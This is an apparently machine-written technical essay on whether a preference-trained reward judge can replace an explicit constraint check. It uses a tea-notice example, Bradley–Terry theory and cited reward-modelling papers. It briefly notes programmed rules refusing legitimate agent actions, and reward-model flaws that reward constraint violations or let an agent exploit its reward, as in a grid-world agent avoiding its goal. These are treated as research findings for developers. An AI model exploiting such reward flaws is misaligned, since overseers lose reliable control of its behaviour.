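# Can a judge trained on preference pairs replace an explicit constraint check?

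## The explicit check, the learned judge and the three jobs a judge may be given

Prompts to a large language model often contain constraints, which are requirements that a response either meets or breaks, such as a length limit, a keyword to include or a topic to leave out. Developers need to know whether responses meet these constraints when they filter outputs before a user sees them, pick one of several drafts, or train a model with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, receives a score (the reward) for each, and shifts towards the kind that scored well. The direct method is an explicit check that goes through the constraints one by one. A common shortcut is to train a second model, the judge, on pairs of responses labelled to show which is better, and use it instead of the explicit check.

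*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest form of the explicit procedure. Each constraint has its own function, which returns 1 if the response satisfies the constraint and 0 if it does not. The procedure multiplies the results, so a response passes only if it satisfies every constraint. Such a procedure is a constraint function, or *f*. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general form, in which the instruction becomes a logical formula that may contain "or", "not" and "if" as well as "and". Its system also reports which constraint failed and how.

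### A notice for a shop shelf

Suppose a shop wants a short notice for a ginger tea that costs $8. The notice must (A) have at most 60 words, (B) state the price and (C) make no health claim. With *x* for the prompt and *y* for the notice, the constraint function is

$$f(x,y) = A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C.$$

This notice passes: "New this week: ginger and lemon tea, blended in small batches and packed in 20 paper sachets. Bright, warm and a little sharp. $8 a box." If we add "It settles the stomach", the notice is still short and still gives the price, but it breaks C, so *f* returns fail.

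The check for constraint A is one line of code, `len(notice.split()) <= 60`. Someone must first decide whether a heading counts towards the limit. *VerIF* (2025), a system that builds checks for training, has its constraint-writing model specify details such as whether a 300-word limit covers the whole text or one section. After that, the count is exact and takes almost no compute. *TellOnce* (2026), which turns users' corrections of coding agents into lasting rules, enforces explicit word limits this way without an extra model call. Language models have been worse at counting words than one might expect. Su and colleagues observed that GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, tended to estimate a word count instead of counting.

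B needs some parsing. A search for a dollar sign followed by digits finds "$8" but misses "eight dollars". It also accepts "$2 off when you buy two boxes", which mentions money but gives no price.

Checking C requires a person or a model to read the notice for its meaning. A list of forbidden words would wrongly reject "no miracle cures, just good tea", which contains "cures" but makes no medical claim, and would miss "your stomach will thank you", which makes one without using a medical term. Weak models do fall back on word lists. When Su and colleagues ran their system on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, it misclassified at least one constraint in 508 of 820 instructions, often treating a topic requirement as something code could check. The code it then wrote looked for a word such as "education" in the text.

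So *f* has to have a reader check C, either a person with written guidance on what counts as a health claim or a model that answers only that question. The function is still explicit, since C is a separate question with its own recorded answer. But the answer's reliability depends on the reader, and "a soothing cup" might or might not count as a health claim. *TellOnce* leaves a rule inactive if its meaning remains ambiguous, which is probably the right policy for C too until the shop has clarified what counts.

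Code has this problem too. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), which trains agents on travel, banking and office tasks under programmed rules, cautions that a verifiable reward is exact to its predicates, "not to the author's intent". In 26 of 71 training runs where the agent completed its task but broke a rule, the rule had refused a legitimate action. Li and colleagues have a language model write their checking functions and keep a function if it runs and gets more than 80% of six test cases right, so a function can fail one case and still be kept. Agreement with *f* is therefore useful only to the extent that someone has tested *f*.

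A rubric is looser than a constraint function. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines it as a set of criteria, which may cover matters of degree such as clarity as well as constraints. A common way to turn a rubric into a reward is to score each criterion, multiply by a weight and add up the results. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses yes-or-no criteria and divides the weighted sum by the total weight, with 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In the tea notice example, the price could be essential, the length important and the health claim a pitfall. The notice that says the tea settles the stomach would then meet the first two criteria and score 1.7 out of 2.6, or 0.65, whereas it fails under *f*.

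### Preference pairs and the judges that learn from them

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response is better. The label may come from a person, another model or an automatic check, and projects use different rules to turn a rubric into a label. In the tea example, the first notice might be labeled "chosen" and the version with the stomach sentence "rejected".

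The older kind of judge is the scalar reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, *r*(*x*, *y*). Pairs contain no such numbers, so training needs an assumption that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, take as the canonical formulation:

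$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers the first response. If the two notices score 5 and 3, the difference is 2 and the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻²), about 0.88. Equal scores give 0.5. Training adjusts the model to make the labels in the data more probable. The penalty for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual label. This is about 0.13 if the chosen notice scores 2 points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

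Scores of −1 and −3 would also give 0.88, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a single score is not the probability that a response is correct, and that estimating that probability requires a separate calibration step.

A generative judge writes its verdict as text. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes one that reads a query and two candidate responses, writes a critique of both and then names the better one. During training, the judge receives a reward of 1 if its choice matches the label and 0 if it does not, regardless of what the critique contains.

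*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for the shift towards generative judges: a scalar score comes with no rationale, and a robust scalar model needs a lot of expert annotation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a large developer's technical report on its Chinese model family, says the developer dropped scalar reward models and now scores hard-to-verify tasks with a generative judge and rubric-guided data. The report describes simple rule-based verifiers and test cases as effective for easy-to-verify tasks.

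### Why anyone would replace the function

People use a learned judge mostly because of constraints like C, and they don't need one if they only have A to enforce. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, advises making a task checkable by program wherever possible, because a program gives the same score every time, immediately and almost for free. The guide reserves learned rewards for open-ended qualities that no program can decide.

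The explicit check becomes more expensive when *f* contains questions that a reader must answer. Gunjal and colleagues generate 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, and in the explicit version of their method a language model evaluates each criterion separately. They sample 16 responses per prompt from a set of about 20,000 medical prompts, so one pass through the set would produce 320,000 responses and require roughly 2.2 to 6.4 million checks. A scalar judge would need one evaluation per response. How much this matters depends on scale and on the price of the reader. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a total of about $12 in judge calls for 50 training steps on a small model, using an inexpensive commercial model to apply the rubrics. At that price, cost alone is a weak reason to give up the explicit check, though human readers are still expensive.

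Different prompts also need different explicit checks. The function for the tea notice can't usefully check a refund letter, which needs its own constraints and checks, whereas a judge accepts any prompt and any response. Using one general set of criteria for all prompts doesn't solve this problem. When Gunjal and colleagues tried a fixed list of generic criteria, it did worse than criteria written for each prompt because it missed what the particular prompts required.

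A judge also gives a graded signal. Gunjal and colleagues train with GRPO, an algorithm that rates each response by how far its reward is from its group's average. If all 16 notices in a group run over 60 words, *f* returns sixteen zeros, no response differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If a judge scores a 62-word notice above a 140-word one, the model can still learn to write shorter notices. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) documents the trade-off between strict checks and model judges in mathematics. One strict checking script rejected the correct answer *f*(*x*) = 2*x* because it was inside a formatting box, while o3, a reasoning model, gave credit to sets of solutions that were only partly right. The paper's method keeps the rule-based verdict as an anchor and uses model scores for finer distinctions. An explicit check can also be graded, by reporting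 how many constraints a response meets or how many words it runs over, so the need for a graded signal is more an argument against pass-or-fail rewards than against explicit checks.

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) contains a clear example of this substitution, in which the task is to choose a plan for recovering from harm on a computer. One option is to show a language model the rubric and have it assess the plans. The other is to have people compare plans under the same rubric and train a reward model on their choices, so that it learns implicitly how much each criterion matters in a given context. This helps when criteria trade off against each other. The tea notice involves no such trade-off, because no amount of charm makes up for a health claim, and a judge that learns to weigh one against the other has not learned *f*.

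### Ranking, accepting, rewarding

"Can the judge stand in for *f*?" is three questions, because judges do three jobs, and each job demands a different kind of agreement.

In ranking, the judge orders several responses to one prompt, usually so that a system can return the top one, which developers call best-of-N sampling. The judge must place responses that pass *f* above responses that fail it. It may order two passing notices in any way, because *f* does not distinguish between them. The usual measure is pair accuracy, the share of pairs that the judge orders as the label does. *RMGAP* (2026), another benchmark for reward models, also reports best-of-N accuracy, which counts an item as correct only if the preferred response beats every alternative. This second measure is much stricter, since a judge that orders 90% of pairs correctly, with independent errors, would put one good notice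 above three bad ones only about 73% of the time (0.9³). The instruction-following part of *RewardBench 2* uses this format, with one response that satisfies a constraint and three that break it, as determined by verifier functions. The relevant measure for ranking is therefore how often a passing response comes first when at least one candidate passes.

If every candidate breaks a constraint, ranking still returns one of them. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) calls this choosing the "least bad" option, and distinguishes a response that is better than the others from one that is good enough.

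Accepting or rejecting a single response is the job that *f* itself does. A scalar judge can do it only with a threshold, accepting the notice if its score is above some number and rejecting it otherwise. For this job, agreement means giving the same verdict as *f* on each response alone, which a good ranking does not guarantee. A judge that gives every passing notice a 9 and every failing notice an 8 ranks without error, but with a threshold of 5 it accepts everything. A false pass is a response that the judge accepts and *f* rejects, and a false fail is the reverse. The two errors rarely do equal harm. A false fail means the shop needs another draft, while a false pass puts a health claim on the shelf. Evaluating a judge for this job therefore requires measuring both kinds of error at its threshold and checking whether one threshold works for every prompt.

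When the judge supplies the reward in training, the model changes in response to its scores, so agreement on a fixed set of responses may not carry over to the responses the model produces later. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the benchmark's outputs differ substantially from those the model produces during training. Malik and colleagues found that performance could drop significantly when the reward model came from a different lineage than the model it was training, so the reward model with the highest benchmark score was not always the best one for training. A judge does this job well for the shop if the notices still have at most 60 words, a price and no health claim after thousands of updates towards whatever the judge scores highly.

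## How a rubric is turned into pairs, and what training on them should recover

The argument for replacing *f* with a judge starts with someone writing a rubric and using it to label many pairs of responses. A model then learns to predict the labels. If it predicts correctly for every possible pair, it must order responses exactly as the rubric does, because an ordering is the set of answers to "which of these two is better?" for every pair. The model is then as good as the rubric for picking the best of several drafts, even if it contains nothing that looks like the written criteria.

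Low Bradley–Terry loss implies agreement with the labels, at least on pairs like the ones measured. When a judge misorders a pair, it assigns the actual label a probability of one half or less, so the loss on that pair is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The average loss on a set of pairs therefore limits how many of them the judge can misorder. For example, an average of 0.07 means that it misorders at most about 10%.

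The argument needs four premises:

- The labels are faithful, meaning that whoever produced them applied the rubric correctly and that the rubric's order puts passing responses above failing ones.
- The training pairs cover the distinctions that matter. If every notice in the data writes the price in digits, no label bears on "eight dollars".
- The model has the capacity to represent the rubric's order, and training finds it.
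- The responses that the judge meets in use come from the same distribution as the training pairs.

Capacity is probably the least worrying of these for a constraint like C, since a large language model can already recognize health claims to some extent and the pairs mostly have to show that those claims are what matters. Faithfulness can fail before training starts, because a rubric alone does not determine which of two responses should win.

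### Three rules for labelling a pair

An aggregation rule, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) calls it, converts a rubric's several assessments of each response into a label, which is a single choice between two responses. Three such rules are worth comparing on the tea notice.

Under constraints-first labelling, a notice that passes *f* ranks above one that fails, and notices with the same verdict are ranked by quality. A single score, 2*f* + *q*, can express this order, where *f* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and quality *q* runs from 0 to 1. Passing notices then score between 2 and 3, and failing ones between 0 and 1.

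A weighted sum adds everything together. Suppose the shop gives A (the word limit) and B (the price) weights of 0.4 each, gives C (no health claim) a weight of 0.2, and adds 0.5 times the quality score. A charming notice that breaks C, with quality 0.9, scores

$$0.4 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 1.25,$$

and a dull notice that meets all three constraints, with quality 0.3, scores

$$0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 1.15.$$

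The notice with the health claim is labeled as the better one. A judge that predicts this label correctly has learned that a health claim is acceptable if the prose is good enough. Here, breaking C lowers the score by 0.2, and 0.4 of extra quality makes up for it. If the qualities of the two notices were independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a notice that breaks only C would beat a compliant one in 18% of comparisons. More data would make the judge better at reproducing this trade-off. Pair accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the judge and the labels agree.

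The shop can fix the weighted sum by making the quality weight smaller than the smallest constraint weight. If the quality weight is 0.15 instead of 0.5, the best notice that breaks C scores 0.95 and the worst compliant notice scores 1.0, so compliant notices always score higher than ones that break a constraint.

Pareto dominance labels a pair only if one response is better on at least one constraint and worse on none. A fully compliant notice dominates every notice that breaks a constraint, so these labels never contradict *f*. The rule discards some pairs, such as a notice that runs too long and a notice with a health claim, because neither dominates the other. Three constraints allow eight patterns of pass and fail, which form 28 pairs, and 19 of those have a winner. If every pattern is equally common, the share of pairs with a winner falls to 25% with 7 constraints and 0.6% with 20.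 Losing these pairs doesn't reduce agreement with *f*, because *f* treats all failing notices alike. But the shop has to keep quality out of the comparison. If quality is added as a dimension, the dull compliant notice no longer dominates the charming one with the health claim, and the data loses the pair for which a label matters most.

The three rules label the same pairs differently:

| Pair of notices | Constraints first | Weighted sum | Pareto dominance |
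|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant, quality 0.3, against one that breaks C, quality 0.9 | Compliant notice wins | Health claim wins, 1.25 to 1.15 | Compliant notice wins |
| Both compliant, quality 0.9 and 0.3 | Better-written notice wins | Better-written notice wins, 1.45 to 1.15 | No label |
| One breaks A, quality 0.6; the other breaks C, quality 0.5 | Overlong notice wins | Health claim wins, 1.05 to 0.90 | No label |

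Constraints-first labelling looks like the better default for a judge meant to replace *f*, since it keeps all the pairs and never labels a violating response as better than a compliant one.

Practice is often closer to the weighted sum. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. For each pair, a language model scores both responses from 0 to 1 on five of the rules, and the response with the higher average is labelled as chosen. The team trained a Bradley–Terry judge with 8 billion parameters on these labels. In January 2025, the judge had the highest safety score on the leaderboard of RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*. As in the tea example, averaging lets high scores on some rules make up for a low score on another. A response that scores 0 on one rule and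 0.9 on the other four averages 0.72, and beats a response that scores 1 on the first rule and 0.6 on the rest, which averages 0.68.

The five rules also change from pair to pair. The method picks those on which the two responses differ most, with a bonus for relevance to the prompt. The advantage is that a rule only one response breaks is likely to be among the five. But this selection can also produce labels that no assignment of scores to the responses could explain. If three responses score (1, 0.5, 0), (0, 1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0, 1) on three rules, and each pair is compared on the single rule where they differ most, the first response beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. Such cycles may be rare with five rules per pair, but the procedure doesn't prevent them.

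### What Bradley–Terry training recovers

Now suppose the labels are the ones the developer wanted. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what a judge gets from them. Most earlier analyses assume that a hidden score produced the preferences. This one starts from the data, and defines for any two responses the probability that the first is the chosen one when the data compare them:

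$$\omega_{12} = \frac{p_{12}}{p_{12} + p_{21}}$$

Here *p*₁₂ is the probability that an entry in the data has prompt *x* with response *y*₁ chosen and *y*₂ rejected, and *p*₂₁ is the probability of the reverse. If the data contain 100 comparisons of two notices and the first is chosen in 88 of them, ω is 0.88.

A Bradley–Terry score can reproduce these probabilities exactly if, and only if, the odds for every compared pair have the form

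$$\frac{p_{12}}{p_{21}} = \frac{h_1}{h_2},$$

with one positive number *h* for each response. Odds then multiply along a chain. If one notice beats a second at 3 to 1, and the second beats a third at 2 to 1, the first must beat the third at 6 to 1. The cycle in the safety-rule example cannot meet this condition.

A developer can guarantee the condition by drawing the chosen and rejected responses independently of each other, for instance from one generator that writes good notices and another that writes bad ones. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the matching score is then

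$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)},$$

the logarithm of how much likelier the good generator is to write the response than the bad one. A notice that the good generator writes 20 times as often scores about 3. The formula takes in every difference between the generators, so if the bad one also happens to write longer sentences, sentence length becomes part of the score, which is one way that shortcuts arise. Pairs made by editing one response into the other break the independence, and the paper warns that the Bradley–Terry model may not suit them.

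What does training do with preferences that fit no score? The paper rewrites the usual training objective as

$$L(r) = C + Z \, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega_{12} \,\big\|\, \sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))\big)\Big].$$

*C* and *Z* are constants, σ is the Bradley–Terry curve that turns a score difference into a probability, and *P̃* describes how often the data compare each pair, whichever response wins. *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ more. Training therefore fits the score whose predicted probabilities are closest to those in the data. If an exact score exists and the model can express it, unlimited data recover the right probabilities. Otherwise training ends at the nearest Bradley–Terry model, called a projection. For the three-response cycle, if the data compare the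 three pairs equally often, the nearest model gives all three responses the same score, so the judge predicts a probability of one half for every pair even though each label was certain.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this with two sets of artificial preferences. The first fitted a Bradley–Terry score exactly. They distorted the second so that no such score fitted it exactly, but the closest score was the same as for the first. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores came close to the target in both cases. The average error in the predicted preference probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the first set and 6.6 for the second. More comparisons would not eliminate the error on the second set, because part of it comes from the form of the model.

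The training objective averages only over pairs that the data compare, which is why the coverage premise matters. Suppose the shop's data compare compliant notices with each other and non-compliant notices with each other, but never compare across the two groups. Adding 10 to the score of every non-compliant notice leaves the differences within each group unchanged, and therefore the loss, yet the judge now ranks every non-compliant notice above every compliant one. With no labels comparing the groups, a real network would rank one against the other using features they share. A shop could easily end up with half of this problem, for example by discarding failing drafts before paying people to compare the rest, so that the data compare only compliant notices.

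### When the labels never vary

Labels from a fixed rubric are too consistent to fit the theory exactly. If *f* always ranks a pair the same way, ω is exactly 1, but no finite difference in scores produces a probability of 1.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study a similar situation in their follow-up, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*. A hidden score determines which response is better. The developer draws *N* responses to a prompt, then uses the best as the chosen response and either the worst or a random one of the others as the rejected response. Widening the learned score difference on a correctly ordered pair always lowers the loss, so no finite set of scores is best unless the developer limits their size. Training recovers the order of the responses better than their scores. In a variant where the developer draws the rejected response independently, the ideal learned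 score ranks every pair as the hidden score does. In the two practical versions, which use the worst or a random response, the ranking matches only approximately, and the discrepancy shrinks as *N* grows.

If the rubric is treated as the hidden score, this nearly proves the argument that a trained judge can replace the explicit check. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model able to express the ideal score, and no ties. A pass-or-fail score alone would leave almost all pairs tied, but constraints-first labelling breaks those ties by quality.

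The same theorem points to a weakness, though. The learned difference between two responses depends on how much of the pool lies between them in the hidden order. In a large pool with *N* = 4 and independently drawn rejected responses, the ideal difference works out at about

$$3 \ln \frac{F(y)}{F(y')},$$

where *F* is the share of the pool that ranks at or below the response. Say that 40% of the shop's drafts break a constraint and that it labels constraints first. The best-written failing notice then sits at the 40th percentile, and a very dull compliant notice sits just above it, at the 41st. Their scores differ by 3 ln(0.41/0.40), or about 0.07. The best compliant notice, at the top of the pool, beats the same failing notice by about 2.7. So even an ideal judge, trained on correct labels, gives nearly equal scores to notices just either side of the boundary that *f* draws, and a small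 estimation error is enough to put a charming health claim above a dull compliant notice.

### Margin, connectivity and a limited supply of pairs

With a limited number of pairs, the judge's scores are only estimates. Pukdee and colleagues show that its accuracy then depends on margin and connectivity.

The margin of a pair is the difference between the two true scores. An estimation error smaller than the margin does not change their order. The margin depends on the rubric's weights. If labellers follow Bradley–Terry probabilities with the weighted sum as the true score, they prefer a compliant notice to an equally well-written one that breaks A about 60% of the time. For C, which has half the weight, the figure is 55%, so the judge would need far more pairs to learn C than to learn A.

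Connectivity measures how well the training pairs can tell apart the scoring functions that the model might learn:

$$\lambda = \inf_{r_1, r_2} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}\big[(\Delta r_1 - \Delta r_2)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_Q(r_1 - r_2)}$$

Δ*r* is the difference between the scores that a function *r* assigns to the two responses in a pair. The numerator measures how much two functions disagree on the training pairs, and the denominator measures how much they disagree on the responses that matter in use, which *Q* describes. The formula takes the worst case over all pairs of functions. For example, one function might reward a dollar sign and another a stated price. If every training notice either gives its price as "$8" or omits it, the two functions agree on all the training pairs. They disagree on a notice that gives the price as "eight dollars", so λ is zero and we cannot tell from the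 training data which function the judge has learned.

The resulting guarantee is

$$\mathrm{Acc} \ge \sup_{k>0}\left[\Pr_Q\big(|\Delta r^*| \ge k\big) - \frac{D \cdot \mathrm{Comp}}{k^2 \lambda}\right].$$

*r*\* is the true score, *D* is a constant, and Comp is larger for more flexible models and generally smaller for larger datasets. Suppose that 95% of pairs have a margin of at least 1 and that the subtracted term at *k* = 1 is 0.10. The judge then orders at least 85% of pairs correctly. If connectivity halves, the subtracted term doubles and the guarantee drops to 75%. Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real judge, since *D* has no stated value and the true score is unknown. The theorem also assumes that the model can express the true score and that scores stay within a limit, and the guarantee weakens steeply as that limit rises. Near-certain rubric labels require large scores,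 so the guarantee is weakest for the kind of labels that matter here. The bound is mainly useful for showing what a developer should worry about.

The synthetic experiments mostly support this. They use 16 items, each a random list of 128 numbers, and a small neural network supplies the true scores. Spacing the scores evenly, which keeps their order but widens the smallest margins, made the trained model noticeably more accurate when there were few comparisons. The gain shrank with more data and was largest on the pairs that had been closest. The researchers then varied the rejected responses from very easy to very hard. Connectivity was about 4 near the middle of the range, 0.03 at the easy extreme and 0.006 at the hard one. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high. Choosing rejected responses to raise connectivity helped only where margins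 were already large.

On real data, the researchers trained four judges, each a linear scoring layer on top of the fixed internal representations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model. Each judge was trained on 10,000 pairs from a different preference dataset. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus mainly on safety, SHP contains human preferences, and UltraFeedback covers general instruction-following. The researchers then tested all four judges on the same UltraFeedback pairs, labelled by a strong existing reward model.

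| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

Moving from safety data to data like the test set raised accuracy by about 8 points, which roughly indicates how much the same-distribution assumption matters. SHP beat both safety datasets despite its smaller margins, and Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to its higher connectivity. Four datasets are weak evidence for an explanation based on both margin and connectivity. PKU-SafeRLHF scored slightly higher than HH-RLHF despite a lower margin and much lower connectivity, although the difference is within the noise.

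At 82.2%, this kind of judge also falls short of "predicts every label". It misordered more than one pair in six, even with training pairs from the right dataset. Some of that gap may come from the test labels, which a different labeller produced, and a larger judge trained in full would probably do better. No constraint function supplied any of these labels, so the table doesn't directly measure agreement with *f*.

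The follow-up uses the theory to recommend which pairs to collect. A larger *N* widens margins but concentrates the comparisons on the extremes, which lowers connectivity. In the synthetic tests, *N* = 8 did better than *N* = 2 when there were few comparisons, but up to 10 points worse with 131,072. For reasoning tasks, the follow-up recommends generating many nearly correct solutions, since the useful comparisons are between those and fully correct ones. When Pukdee and colleagues instead shifted the pool for a set of school mathematics problems towards its highest-scoring responses, accuracy fell. For the shop, the equivalent would be to collect many well-written notices that break one constraint and many plain notices that break none.

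### From a written constitution to a preference model

Developers were turning written principles into preference labels well before this theory existed. The best-known early case is *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers wanted to train an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm, so they instead used about ten principles written in plain language, which they called a constitution.

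For the reinforcement learning stage, the assistant wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. Given the prompt, both responses and a principle, a language model then answered a multiple-choice question about which response was better under that principle. These answers became the harmlessness labels. The team mixed them with human helpfulness labels, trained a preference model (a scalar judge) on the mixture, and used its scores as the reward. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human harmlessness labels.

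To test whether a language model could do the labelling, Bai and colleagues used 438 pairs of responses that they had ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Models already got well over 90% of the 221 older pairs right, so the team wrote 217 harder ones. Letting the model reason before answering improved its accuracy considerably. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would be competitive with a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels. These results are evidence about the labeller's faithfulness, but they don't establish that a preference model trained on its labels follows the constitution.

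The mixture of labels also makes it harder to treat that preference model as a stand-in for the constitution. Only the harmlessness labels came from the principles, but the model's single score covers both helpfulness and harmlessness. Nothing in the procedure gives harmlessness absolute priority, so a harmful response could outscore a harmless one if it were helpful enough, much as the charming notice beat the compliant one. Li, Gao and colleagues also object that picking principles at random can bring in irrelevant ones, like applying traffic law to a cybercrime case.

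Recent successors keep the written principles but change the training that follows. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trains models on short constitutions in several stages, including reinforcement learning with rewards from a constitution judge, and measures how well the model has learned the rules before relying on that learning. The rules include honesty, avoiding harm, and a preference for certain cheeses. The cheese rule is useful because if a model was already fairly honest, its honesty after training is little evidence of what the training added. The same test would suit a preference-trained judge, because a judge that enforces an invented constraint must have learned it from the pairs.

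*OpenRubrics* (2025) trains one model to write a rubric for each prompt and another to predict the preference label using that rubric. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by learning the rubrics from the labels. Its rubric writer earns a reward whenever the judge, given the rubric, picks the response labelled as preferred. The paper reports an average gain of 4.7% on reward-model benchmarks. However, the argument for substitution requires labels derived from a rubric, and this method derives the rubric from the labels. A rubric learned this way describes whatever makes the labels predictable, so if labellers favoured health claims, a rubric that rewarded health claims would earn a high reward.

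*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on faithful labels. The researchers turned the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 into 329 separately scored items, and used 89 of them in their experiments. Three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) each scored candidate responses on the items and also ranked the same responses using the constitution as a guide. The researchers then fitted weights to the items so that the weighted sum of the scores predicted each model's rankings.

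The constitution discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The weight on sycophancy was nevertheless positive when fitted to Gemma's rankings, near zero for Qwen, and negative only for GPT-OSS. Because the fit included 89 items, some of Gemma's positive weight could belong to another behaviour that often accompanies sycophancy. Still, all three models had the same written rule and their labels treated sycophancy differently, so the description "labelled according to the constitution" is weak assurance that the labels follow it. Because each item had its own weight, the researchers could see the problem and correct it by changing that weight. They also tried a version that forces the weight of every undesirable behaviour to be zero or below.

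In a task where the model recommends one of two jobs, they then flipped a growing share of the preference labels towards gender stereotypes and trained both ordinary neural reward models and rubric-based ones on them. They used each reward model to choose responses for a further round of training. GPT-OSS models trained with the neural reward models gave markedly more stereotyped recommendations as the share of flipped labels rose, and the bias carried over to film recommendations, which were not part of the training. With the rubric-based rewards, the recommendations barely changed, because the rubric scored whether a response treated people differently by gender and had no item for which gender the response favoured. The neural reward models learned the labels and generalised from them, as the argument for substituting a judge requires.

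## What pairwise labels leave undetermined

Suppose the shop has unlimited pairs, every label is correct, and the judge orders every pair as the rubric does. Pair accuracy is then 100%, the best that pairwise training can achieve. The judge may still be unable to replace *f*, because some of what *f* reports doesn't affect which response wins a comparison, so more comparisons won't reveal it.

### The pass mark

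Both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores. If a score *r*(*x*, *y*) fits the labels, then so does

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + b(x),$$

where *b*(*x*) is any number that depends on the prompt but not on the response. It cancels in every comparison, so the training loss is the same whatever *b* is.

Suppose the shop uses one judge for tea notices and refund letters, each with three constraints. The judge's score is *b*(*x*) minus the number of constraints the response breaks, and *b* happens to be 0 for the notice prompt and 2 for the letter prompt.

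| Response | Constraints broken | Verdict of *f* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0 | Pass | 0 |
| Notice | 1 | Fail | −1 |
| Letter | 0 | Pass | 2 |
| Letter | 1 | Fail | 1 |
| Letter | 2 | Fail | 0 |

The judge orders every pair of notices and every pair of letters correctly, but no single cutoff separates passes from failures. Any cutoff that accepts the compliant notice also accepts a letter that breaks two constraints. Rejecting the letter with one violation requires a cutoff so high that it rejects every notice, compliant or not.

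The loss does not push the offsets of different prompts toward a common value, although similar prompts probably get similar offsets because a real network computes all its scores with the same weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore advises against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

Centring the scores doesn't make zero the line between passing and failing. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores unique by requiring them to add up to zero, which puts zero at the average score of the items compared. If four drafts break 1, 1, 2 and 2 constraints, their centred scores are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so two drafts score above zero even though all four fail.

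Calibration helps only if it takes the prompt into account. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* calls for a separate calibration step, but that step can't fix the shop's judge if it receives only the score. The judge gives a 0 both to a compliant notice and to a letter with two violations.

None of this affects ranking, which compares responses to one prompt. It usually doesn't affect rewarding either, because *b*(*x*) disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. The exception is a judge that scores the separate steps of a task whose length can vary. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid on which an agent gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, preferences between equally long stretches of behaviour don't change, but each step now earns +1 and the best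 policy is to avoid the goal forever. In the paper's grid-world experiments, rewards learned from such preferences led to catastrophically poor behaviour unless a workaround was added.

### Learning where zero is

To fix the pass mark, someone has to label responses as passing or failing on their own. An influential early method came from Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, who worked with a 7-billion-parameter model of that period. Crowdworkers marked each response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, which makes the safety label a small constraint function. They also ranked the responses to each prompt by harmlessness, separately from helpfulness. The team then trained a "cost model", a scalar judge whose score *C* rises with harm, on both kinds of label. For one pair, its loss is

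$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big).$$

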